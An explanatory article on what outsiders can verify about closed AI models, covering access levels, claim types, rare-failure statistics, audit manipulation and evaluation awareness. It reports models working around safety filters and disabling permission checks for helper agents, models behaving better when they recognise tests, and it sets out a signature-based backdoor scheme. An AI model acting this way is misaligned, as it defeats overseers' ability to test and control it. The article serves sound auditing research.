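# What outsiders can and cannot verify about closed AI models

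## Closed models, forms of access and kinds of claims

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Everyone else uses it through a product, such as a chat application, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. The most capable models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all closed. These companies publish a system card with a major release, a long document that describes how they tested the model and what they concluded about its safety. Regulators, customers and researchers rely on these documents, but hardly any of them can inspect the model itself to check whether the documents are right. What they can check depends on their access and on the kind of claim.

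### What an API returns

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model without restriction, inspect every intermediate step and train it further. Once a copy is out, nobody can recall it, which is one reason developers keep the weights private.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If *zᵢ* is the logit of token *i*, its probability is

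*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T*, the temperature, is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and starts again. An API ordinarily returns only the tokens it drew. A customer who reads "yes" therefore does not learn whether "yes" had a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, and the same prompt may bring a different answer the next time.

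### The model and the served system

Customers reach a closed model through a good deal of other software and never work with the weights directly. A system prompt, which the user usually does not see, gives the model standing instructions. Filters check inputs and outputs. Routing rules may send a request to another model, and monitoring systems check for misuse.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable is open to the public, while Mythos is limited to vetted users. In Fable, a probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and escalates anything that looks like cybersecurity to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, a flagged request then goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters fired so consistently during cybersecurity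 tests that Anthropic describes Fable's performance on them as nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. An outsider who tested Fable's hacking ability would therefore have measured mostly Opus 4.8.

The successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, adds that flagged cybersecurity queries go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5 in most applications, while API customers have to configure the fallback themselves. The same question can therefore be handled differently in an application and through the API. The benchmark scores on that page also need careful reading, because most come from Fable 5.2 with safeguards on, but the cybersecurity and protein-design scores come from Mythos 5.2.

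System prompts also affect results. In Anthropic's tests of the 5.1 model, the safety instructions in its chat application's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, so a tester using the API without that prompt should expect a different refusal rate. Monitoring may matter to a tester even when it doesn't change an individual answer. OpenAI applies misalignment monitoring to all external use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) warned in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* that developers may suspend the accounts of researchers who probe models for weaknesses, and that undisclosed changes to models and filters make experiments hard to repeat.

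Some claims carry over from one product to another. At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred a similar level for Fable 5, since both run on the same underlying model. That inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from the model's weights, but it would fail for behaviour that depends on the filters.

### Forms of access

Every customer can sample a model, which means sending it prompts and reading the text that comes back. Selected evaluators sometimes also see the chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before its answer.

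An API can return token probabilities along with the text, as logarithms called logprobs, though developers have been withdrawing this feature. With a fine-tuning API, the customer uploads example data, the developer trains the model further on it, and the customer can then use the altered model without seeing its weights. OpenAI has been winding down its well-known fine-tuning service.

Another form of access is to versions of a model that ordinary customers cannot use. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. A helpful-only model follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse requests. Developers use helpful-only versions because refusals can hide ability. Several of Anthropic's biology scores for Mythos 5.1 come from an earlier helpful-only version because refusals had lowered the results. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed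 on a small fraction of the tasks.

A deeper form of access includes the model's internals, such as activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes for a particular input, and gradients show how a small change to any number inside the model would change the result. Full access also includes the weights.

Outside evaluators can also be given access to a company's documents and staff, and an assessment can rely more on these than on the model itself. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research. It relied primarily on information from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee), together with background knowledge of earlier models. METR supplemented this with its own tests, which consisted of three tasks run over 10 business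 days through an API with visible reasoning. It said it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Some evaluators have since worked inside the companies.

Structured access means negotiated arrangements that give chosen outsiders more access than the public API does, but less than they would have with the weights. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed the literature and interviewed AI researchers to learn what such an arrangement should offer. They found that lack of access often held research back, but that the access needed varied greatly between research areas. Harrington and Vermeulen looked at six developers and found that in 2024 many APIs offered sampling and fine-tuning, but researchers often had no access to base models or filters, and the leading developers did not open their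 training data.

### Two ways of grading access

The usual terms for access to a model come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapts them to AI and adds two more. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and study outputs. That is enough for test sets, hand-written attacks and automated attacks that need no view of the internals. Grey-box access gives a limited view inside, for example of token probabilities, which can guide an attack. White-box access is full access to weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune. De facto white-box access, one of the added terms, lets an auditor run any procedure on the model indirectly but not copy its weights. According to the paper's chart, it allows every technique that white-box access allows, apart from copying. If that is right, fear of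 theft is a reason to withhold a copy of the weights but not to refuse white-box methods.

The second added term, outside-the-box access, covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, documentation, training data and internal test results. It is separate from access to the model itself, so an auditor who has the full weights but none of this information cannot examine the developer's methods or data.

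In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) kept the three colours and also graded information and time. They combined the colours with these two grades into access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the level before it. They then matched each level to a phrase in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The matching is their own interpretation, and they expect to revise it.

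| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries before release; checkpoints from training; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; intended behaviour; system prompt and tools; assertions about internal test results; list, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
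| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over sampling; logprobs; the filters' responses | Tool configurations and sampling settings; detailed methods of internal evaluations | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom training objective; direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of datasets and how the developer selected them; design of the agent software; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; safety training data; rules for employees' access | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

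The two schemes classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues count it as a white-box technique, whereas Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and count fine-tuning as white-box only if the evaluator also sets the training objective. Charnock and colleagues also describe their AL2 as grey-box, although it excludes the limited view of activations that their definition of grey-box allows. Readers of an evaluation report therefore learn little from the label "grey-box" unless the report also lists what the evaluator could do.

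An ordinary API customer does not have even AL1 access, which requires access before release, versions without refusal training and the ability to turn the filters off. Selected evaluators can also fall short of AL1. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, half the AL1 minimum, and Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluators of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

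### Five kinds of claims

Developers make different kinds of safety claims, which differ in what would have to be true for them to hold. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains all five kinds relevant here.

A behaviour claim describes what a model does in response to a request. For example, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious requests to act as a coding or computer-use agent about as often as other recent Claude models do.

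A failure-rate claim states how often something goes wrong. During internal use, Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. The company put these cases at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure depends on what the monitor counts and which tasks employees gave the model, and outsiders see neither. OpenAI's comparable claim for GPT-6 Astra is relative to its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

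An absence claim is a claim that a model does not know, do or contain something. Anthropic concludes, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 cannot stand in for the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. It also reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Strictly, this second statement describes the result of a search, so readers have to judge how good the search was before concluding that the model does not sandbag.

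Provenance claims are about the data that went into a model. Anthropic says that its web crawler follows website operators' crawling instructions and does not access pages behind a password or login. The wording seems to be standard text, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports no meaningful difference between the training section of the next card and those of earlier ones.

Process claims are about what the developer did, and small details can matter. Anthropic states at the start of its summary of catastrophic-risk findings that all evaluations "in this section" used the final version of Mythos 5.1. According to the biology pages that follow, however, several scores came from an earlier helpful-only version. "This section" may mean only the summary. A careful reader can notice the apparent inconsistency, but could not tell from the model's answers which version produced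 a given score. In another case, Anthropic made the correction itself, in a changelog entry two days after the date on its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It changed the effort setting reported as Fable 5's best on one benchmark from "max" to "high".

### Verifying, refuting and raising confidence

To verify a claim is to obtain evidence that would be impossible or very unlikely if the claim were false, and to refute it is to obtain evidence that would be impossible if it were true. One is usually easier than the other. A single harmful answer refutes the claim "the model always refuses this", but no number of refusals verifies it. Conversely, a single success verifies the claim "the model can do this", but failures do not refute it. A single answer is not usually enough to verify or refute a claim about a rate.

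Most evidence does neither and only moves confidence. How far it should move follows from Bayes' rule. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*,

odds of *C* after *E* = odds of *C* before × P(*E* if *C* is true) / P(*E* if *C* is false)

When the last fraction is close to 1, even a large amount of evidence provides almost no support. Suppose a tester asks Fable 5.1 for a hundred software exploits and receives none that works. This is some evidence that Fable's safeguards hold, but almost no evidence that the underlying model cannot write exploits, because the filters would have produced much the same result whether or not it could. The underlying model can in fact write them. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced complete exploits in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a test built on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Casper and colleagues point out more generally that black-box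 access does not let an auditor study filters separately from the rest of the system.

Each kind of claim therefore raises a different question under each form of access.

| Claim | Text samples | Token probabilities | Fine-tuning API | Deeper negotiated access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Do refusals extend to prompts nobody tried? | How close did a refusal come to compliance? | How much training does it take to remove refusals? | Does the model refuse with the filters off? |
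| Failure rate | How many queries does a rare failure take to find? | Can probabilities reveal failures too rare to sample? | Does further training make a rare failure common? | Do internal logs support the published rate? |
| Absence | Is a wrong answer ignorance or concealment? | Does the right answer keep a telling probability? | Does the knowledge come back suspiciously fast? | Do activations still carry the knowledge? |
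| Provenance | Does verbatim recall identify a training text? | Does an unusually high probability identify one? | Does training bring out memorised text? | Do the data records belong to this model? |
| Process | Does a re-run reproduce the published score? | Do probabilities show which version answered? | Can better elicitation explain a gap in scores? | Do logs and staff accounts match the published procedure? |

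## What a finite set of answers can prove

A single transcript can prove that a model can design a virology experiment, because only one prompt has to bring out a sound design. Proving that the model never will would require ruling this out for every possible prompt.

A single transcript can prove that a model is able to produce a sound design, but only if the transcript is genuine and came from the named model rather than a fallback that answered in its place. Someone competent must also confirm that the design is sound, and the model must not have copied it from the prompt or a web search. If these conditions hold, the claim stands whatever the model does afterwards. The claim is modest, though, because one success in a thousand attempts doesn't show that the model can produce such a design reliably.

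No number of transcripts can prove that a model never gives a certain kind of answer, because there are too many prompts to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts of just 20 tokens. A tester who had sent a million of them every second since the universe began would have tried fewer than 10²⁴. Trying each prompt once wouldn't be enough either, because the model may answer the same prompt differently the next time.

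### Two models with the same answers

Suppose model A never learned virology because its developer kept the subject out of the training data. Model B learned virology, and its developer then trained it to answer as though it hadn't. A tester asks each model the same 10,000 virology questions and gets the same mistakes and the same "I don't know" replies from both. Either model was equally likely to give these answers, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the odds that a model never learned virology rather than being trained to hide it.

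*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes a formal version of this problem. The auditor starts with a class of models that the provider might be running and, after each answer, discards those that would have answered differently. The diameter is how far the property of interest can vary among the remaining "plausible" models. An audit is manipulation-proof if the diameter is below a chosen tolerance. For A and B, the property could be the share of virology questions that some prompt can get the model to answer correctly. If that share is 0 for A and 1 for B, and both are still plausible, the diameter is 1 and the audit has not narrowed the range in which the share could lie.

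The evidence needed to tell them apart depends on how consistently B withholds its knowledge. B may reveal it in response to an unusual prompt, such as a question in another language or one hidden inside a coding task. More prompts can then help if they differ in kind from the first 10,000, and a few correct answers too specific to be guesses would identify B. If B withholds the knowledge on every prompt, the tester needs evidence other than B's answers: token probabilities that slightly favor correct answers, knowledge that returns during brief fine-tuning faster than B could have learned it anew, activations that still encode the knowledge, or records of the training data.

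In that last case, the difference matters a good deal to a customer who can fine-tune the model or a thief who has the weights, but not to a customer who can only send prompts, because neither model will help.

In practice, testers generalise from samples. This is reasonable if the prompts resemble real use, the provider serves the tester what it serves everyone else, and the model behaves the same when tested as in ordinary use, but any of these assumptions can be wrong.

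### Prompts that resemble real use

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the model fails on prompt *x*, and *P*(*x*) the share of real use that consists of *x*. The failure rate in use is

*R* = Σₓ *P*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

A tester who draws prompts from a different distribution, *Q*, estimates the failure rate under *Q* instead of *P*. Suppose a model fails on 10% of long agentic tasks, in which it uses tools over many steps, and never on short questions. If real use is half agentic tasks and half short questions, the true failure rate is 5%. A test set with only 5% agentic tasks will give a rate of about 0.5%, and a larger test set with the same mix will give a more precise estimate of that wrong figure.

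Outsiders generally lack the logs of real use that developers have. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled real conversations from public datasets and crowdsourced links for *EvalDetectBench*, a study by the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute. They concede that this pool is unlikely to match any provider's actual traffic.

Even a perfect match would leave rare inputs untested. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside firm. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a fairly small set of held-out applications, so the firm would find it hard to lie about it. But that check will miss strange behaviour on particular, rare applications.

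### Providers that treat testers differently

A provider can unintentionally give testers an unrepresentative system. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard against using the model to develop rival frontier models. By the time it revised the system card two days later, it had replaced that safeguard with a different one. Results from testing the original safeguard at launch soon no longer applied to the system customers were using.

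Researchers have also studied audits that the audited company manipulates. They mostly study simple classifiers and fairness, where they can calculate exactly how much cheating it takes to fool an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what came up. The regulators saw a cleaner library, and Meta avoided the cost of verifying advertisers systematically.

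Godinot and colleagues then work out how few answers a provider must falsify. Their auditor measures the gap *d* between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions, and the provider passes if the gap is no larger than ε. Changing one answer moves the gap by at most 1/*n*ₘᵢₙ, where *n*ₘᵢₙ is the size of the smaller group in the audit. The provider therefore has to change at least

*m* = ⌈(|*d*| − ε) × *n*ₘᵢₙ⌉

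answers. To hide an excess of 0.01 in an audit of 400 queries, split equally between the groups, it needs to change two.

The auditor can plant canaries, which are queries whose true answers it already has from another source. If there are *k* canaries among *n* queries, and each has a probability *q* of going unrecognised, the chance of catching a provider that changed *m* answers is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ

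If two out of every 400 answers are changed, the chance that at least one of 20 perfectly disguised canaries receives a changed answer is about 10%. With 100 canaries, the chance is about 39%.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only one audit interface cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, so a second source of information is essential. Without one, the audit establishes only that the interface complies. According to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), prior knowledge of what honest answers should look like can help. The paper also notes that a provider can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the queries before answering any.

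Godinot and colleagues propose making the provider answer many more queries than the auditor needs. The auditor then retrieves the answers to its chosen subset through a cryptographic method that hides the choice from the provider. A cheating provider must therefore falsify many more answers, which makes it more likely to hit a canary. The proposal assumes a regulator with the power to impose the protocol. It would also need to be adapted for chatbots, because their answers vary from run to run and one mismatch with a canary proves little.

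An easier precaution for a public chatbot is to repeat some of the tests from ordinary customer accounts and compare the results. To detect manipulation more directly, auditors probably need access to the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that such access matters more for this task than extra queries or computing power.

### Backdoors that no query can find

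Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result, which holds even if the provider serves everyone exactly the same model. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key change the model's output by altering the input slightly. Their construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check a signature. It works as follows:

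1. The developer takes any trained classifier and adds a signature check that runs alongside it.
2. The check reads part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it.
3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every input that anyone would send, the original classifier's answer goes out unchanged.
4. If the signature is valid, the check takes over and returns whatever the developer has chosen.

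A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the clean and backdoored classifiers differ. No efficient algorithm can do that, and sending more queries doesn't help. These two classifiers are a version of A and B that a developer could build. With a closed model, the developer could run the signature check in the surrounding software instead of hiding it in the network.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle P versus NP. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) have found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the assumption still stands. The construction works with essentially any secure signature scheme, and the two companies say that the US standards body's post-quantum standards, which include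 a signature scheme, are unaffected.

Having the weights would sometimes help. Goldwasser and colleagues don't disguise the check in their signature construction, so an inspector might notice it. They also give constructions that tamper only with the random numbers used in training and stay hidden even from someone with the full weights and training data. These cover simple networks with one hidden layer, and they call them a proof of concept. One relies on the hardness of problems about general lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Anthropic's models recently found a theoretical quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. However, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that Anthropic reported no better attack on general, unstructured lattices and that some of its results strengthen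 the case for them.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, sets a limit on what attackers can hide if they can influence a model only through the labels of examples slipped into its training data. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this, as no backdoor was both effective and impossible for the defender to reconstruct. The result gives an API customer little assurance, because it assumes a defender who has the weights and a supply of known triggers. It also doesn't constrain the developer, who can write to the weights directly.

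This rules out a general test that could certify a model free of backdoors from queries alone, but it is not evidence that any company has planted one.

### Models that recognise tests

The remaining premise concerns the model's behaviour. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and to act differently because of it. These two abilities need separate measurements.

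To measure how well models recognize tests, Li and colleagues showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange looked like part of a benchmark. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each closed family (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), the newest model did best. The top scorer was Claude Opus 4.6, which several generations have since superseded. Because the models were asked outright, Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

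Models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which Claude Mythos Preview voiced such awareness 0.8% of the time, while probes of its internals found unvoiced awareness 6.5% of the time. A tester who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of this awareness.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 in a joint project with the company. Removing passages in which o3 suspected a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning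 models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. That finding covers only awareness that models put into words.

Newer models may be more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and the author calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also hardly cheated on most of the author's purpose-built traps but did cheat on an ordinary coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws, which is what one would expect if it recognises the traps.

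*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes similar evidence from Anthropic's own system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internals linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

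Suppose an unsafe model has probability *r* of recognising a whole test suite and behaving well throughout. The probability of a clean result is then at least *r* for an unsafe model and at most 1 for a safe one, so by Bayes' rule a clean result multiplies the odds of safety by at most 1/*r*. That limit is 1.25 if *r* is 0.8 and 20 if *r* is 0.05, however many prompts the suite contains. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

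A test can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it detects that nothing real is at stake.

An outsider can run the same task with and without a cue that it is a test, as peralice did. A large difference refutes the claim that the model behaves consistently, but no difference proves little if the model recognised the test even without the cue. Suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested would be a better experiment. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some kinds of misbehaviour increase. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do this too, but no ordinary API allows it.

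### Claims about rates

A developer could fairly object that hardly anyone needs proof of absence. Many useful claims are statistical, such as the claim that fewer than one in a thousand ordinary requests gets a harmful answer. A random sample of ordinary requests can support that claim to any chosen level of confidence without anyone knowing what else is in the model, though a lower claimed rate requires a larger sample. The bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example can verify its classifier's accuracy, with or without a backdoor, because the inputs that trigger the backdoor practically never turn up by chance. Likewise, "ordinary users almost never get correct virology protocols from this model" may be true of both A and B.

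This is true but incomplete, and it suggests how to test. If testers send real tasks through ordinary accounts, the prompts resemble real use, the provider has little to single out, and the model has no artificial test to detect. A declared audit that checks a statistical claim with artificial questions has none of these protections, and if the result is close to the threshold, two altered answers may reverse it.

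Averages are much less useful against deliberate attackers, who don't pick their prompts at random. If one prompt in a billion unlocks B's virology knowledge, B's average record will look excellent, but anyone who finds that prompt can reuse it and share it.

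## Query budgets and the search for rare failures

The size of the random sample needed to support a claimed failure rate follows from a short calculation. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of queries, and the result of one query has no bearing on the next, the probability of *n* answers without a single failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100 this comes to about 37%, so a hundred clean answers are quite likely even from a model that fails once in a hundred. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

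(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model shows no failure in *n* independent queries, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand queries with no failure therefore support the claim that the model fails less than 0.3% of the time. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of that size would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends, by Bayes' rule, on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

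Some published claims would take a manageable number of queries to test. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 evaded controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Supporting that figure would take about 30,000 queries with no evasion, but they would have to use Anthropic's internal tasks, which outsiders don't have.

### One failure in a million

To support a claim that a model fails less than once in a million queries, a tester needs three million answers with no failures. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. At those prices, three million questions of 200 tokens cost $4,800, and answers of 500 tokens cost $60,000. If the model instead writes 5,000 tokens per query, including its reasoning, the total passes $600,000.

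The time needed depends on the customer's tier. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets a monthly spending cap for each tier and limits requests and tokens per minute. These queries reach the output token limit long before the request limit. The table is based on the assumptions that the page's three sets of limits apply to its three standard tiers in order, and that its entry for "Claude Fable 5.x" covers 5.2.

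| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Output tokens per minute | Three million queries at full speed | Three million queries under the cap | Lowest failure rate a month's clean queries can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 100,000 | 10.4 days | almost 11 years | 1 in 7,700 |
| Build | $1,000 | 300,000 | 3.5 days | over 5 years | 1 in 15,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 800,000 | 1.3 days | 1.3 days | 1 in 3.1 million |

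The spending cap therefore restricts a small research group far more than the rate limit does. A tester on the Start tier would use up the month's allowance in about two hours. Customers can ask for a higher cap, and those on a custom tier have no cap.

Users send the same number of queries much faster. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, according to TechRound. At that volume, users would send three million prompts in under two minutes, and a failure that occurs once in a million prompts would happen about 2,500 times a day. Traffic has probably grown since. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI also found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Even a one-in-a-billion failure would occur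 two or three times a day at the 2025 volume, and testing for it at Fable 5.2's prices would cost about $65 million.

A model also has to be much better than the bound to be likely to pass. One that fails once in two million queries meets the one-in-a-million bound but has only a 22% chance of completing three million queries without a failure. For a 95% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about one in 58 million. A larger test that allows a few failures is more likely to pass a model that meets the bound, but it costs more.

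### Why real tests need more queries

The rule of three assumes independent queries. If the tester draws each prompt afresh from real use and takes one answer to each, the rule holds for the average failure rate, even if some prompts are much riskier than others. But test sets often consist of a few thousand templates with many variants of each, and variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together. The standard correction divides the number of queries by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 3,000 templates, 1,000 variants of each and a correlation of only 0.1, three million queries are equivalent to about 30,000 independent ones, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from one in a million to one in ten thousand.

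Repeating one prompt measures only how often the model fails on that prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this with 313 plainly harmful requests and five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers to each request were randomly sampled, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B had the same result on the first measure but 64% on the second. Comparisons that take one answer per prompt can therefore miss real differences in safety between models.

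Wording mattered even more. The same researchers had another model paraphrase nearly all the requests 25 times each, without attempting a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals). For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. A tester who sent only the original wording three million times would expect about three harmful answers, and would not learn that a slight rewording makes them far more likely.

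Nobody can read three million answers, so another model usually grades them. If the grader catches a fraction *s* of the real failures, a clean report on *n* queries supports an upper bound of only 3/(*sn*) on the failure rate. A grader that catches 60% therefore raises the requirement from three million queries to five million. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand will produce about 3,000 false alarms in three million answers, and the tester has to find perhaps three real failures among them. A larger sample won't reveal a kind of failure that the grader always misses. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their own grader is fallible, and that a capable misaligned system could cause harm in ways that graders don't detect.

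Long agent tasks multiply the cost. A task that takes 100,000 output tokens costs $4 in output alone, so three million of them would cost $12 million and take about 260 days at the fastest rate in the table. Anthropic's 0.01% is a rate per completion, meaning a single response, and an agent produces many completions in one task. If each completion failed independently at that rate, about 2% of tasks with 200 completions would contain at least one failure. But failures probably cluster, because a model that has found a way round a permission check may use it again a few steps later. A tester therefore can't count the 200 steps of one task as 200 independent queries.

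### Searching instead of sampling

When failures are rare, plain sampling uses nearly the whole query budget on prompts that produce none. An adaptive search keeps the prompts that came closest to causing a failure, varies them and tries again. The tester needs only the model's text and some way to score how close each answer came to a failure, so an ordinary API customer can do this.

A failure found this way is weak evidence of how often the model fails, because prompts selected for their effect don't represent ordinary use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search may find failures so rare that no user would ever meet them, and may miss more common ones because it explored the wrong kind of prompt or got stuck.

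Some methods estimate a failure rate from a guided search by splitting a rare event into stages. If an answer has to pass six stages on the way to a failure, and a tenth of answers get through each, the failure has a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A thousand samples at each stage can then give a usable estimate, provided that the stages lead to the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks probabilities down in this way and sets the stages adaptively, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The paper reports that a rival method, which searches the space of possible prompts, often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and so returns an estimate of zero. That error is tiny in absolute terms but serious for anyone planning to serve a billion prompts, so this field prefers measures of error that penalise it.

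*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single answer. At intervals, the method moves the sampling budget towards the half-written answers that look most likely to end in the failure. All the text still comes from the original model, and nobody has to train a second one. But the signal that guides the method comes from the model's internal representations, which ordinary APIs don't return. An outsider could try to score the half-written text instead, if the API let the model resume from it, though an answer that ends in the failure may show no early sign of it.

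### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling also aims to make the failure common enough to study, and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws *k* answers from a second model, altered to misbehave more often, and computes

estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *h*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if answer *xᵢ* is harmful and 0 if it is not, *p*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that the real model would give that answer, and *q*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that the altered model would. If 100 of 1,000 sampled answers are harmful, and the real model is 100,000 times less likely than the altered model to give each of them, the estimate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one in a million.

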